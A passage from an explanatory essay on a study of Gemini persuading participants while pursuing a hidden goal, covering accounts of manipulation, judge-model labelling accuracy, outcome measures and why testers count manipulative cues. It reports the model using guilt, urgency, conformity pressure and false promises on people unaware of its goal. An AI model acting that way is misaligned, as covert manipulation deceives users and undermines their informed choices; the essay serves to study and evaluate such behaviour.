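On the hidden-influence account, the study's most important feature is that nobody who talked to Gemini knew about its goal. The cues don't measure this. The definition reported by Bengio and colleagues, influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, would therefore cover the whole non-explicit condition, including the 91 per cent of replies that contained no cue. Akbulut and colleagues should perhaps agree, since they say that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals. The participants didn't seem to suspect much. Those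 in the policy studies gave the non-explicit version an average of 3.7 out of 5 for offering a balanced and objective perspective.

Applying the reason-tracking account requires knowing what the model would have said if the facts had been different, which a count of cues in one conversation can't show. The pressure account fits the list better, since guilt, urgency and conformity are all ways of pressuring someone, but it doesn't cover false promises, which don't pressure anyone.

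Even a well-chosen cue can be hard to recognise. The judging model was 95 per cent accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled, but on a set made up largely of borderline cases it agreed with ordinary people's labels only 57 per cent of the time. On a small sample of these cases, experts' agreement with ordinary people was no better than chance, and their agreement with the model was only slightly better. Other researchers had the same trouble labelling tactics in chatbot conversations. These disagreements don't matter much when comparing 30 per cent with 9 per cent, but if a regulator set a limit of, say, 5 per cent, the result would depend on how borderline cases were labelled.

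The measure of outcomes doesn't show whether people were manipulated, because they may have changed their minds for good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call it *persuasive* efficacy. It doesn't show harm either. Each supplement had advantages and drawbacks, so someone who switched hadn't necessarily made a mistake. Sabour and colleagues avoided this second problem by making some of the options clearly harmful.

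### Why testers look for signs in advance

Akbulut and colleagues still have good reasons for counting cues. A company has to decide whether to release a model before the public has used it, when it can reliably observe only the model's behaviour. Researchers can't ethically expose people to significant harm to find out whether a model would cause it. And if Kantians are right that a failed attempt to manipulate someone still wrongs that person, attempts are worth counting whether or not they succeed.

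The study gives little evidence that a high count of cues predicts harm. If a high count did, a company could screen a model without recruiting thousands of people. The study does give evidence that a hidden goal makes cues more likely. In conversations with simulated users, the judge found cues in 1.9 per cent of replies when the model had instructions simply to help someone decide, and in 22.3 per cent when it had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. Testers can therefore learn something by checking how a model behaves when its operator gives it a hidden goal, and a regulator can learn something by asking the operator for the model's instructions.

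Companies will still have to test models on people in more than one setting. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. If Google had studied only health, where a hidden goal by itself switched no more people than the cards did, it might have concluded that hidden goals were harmless.
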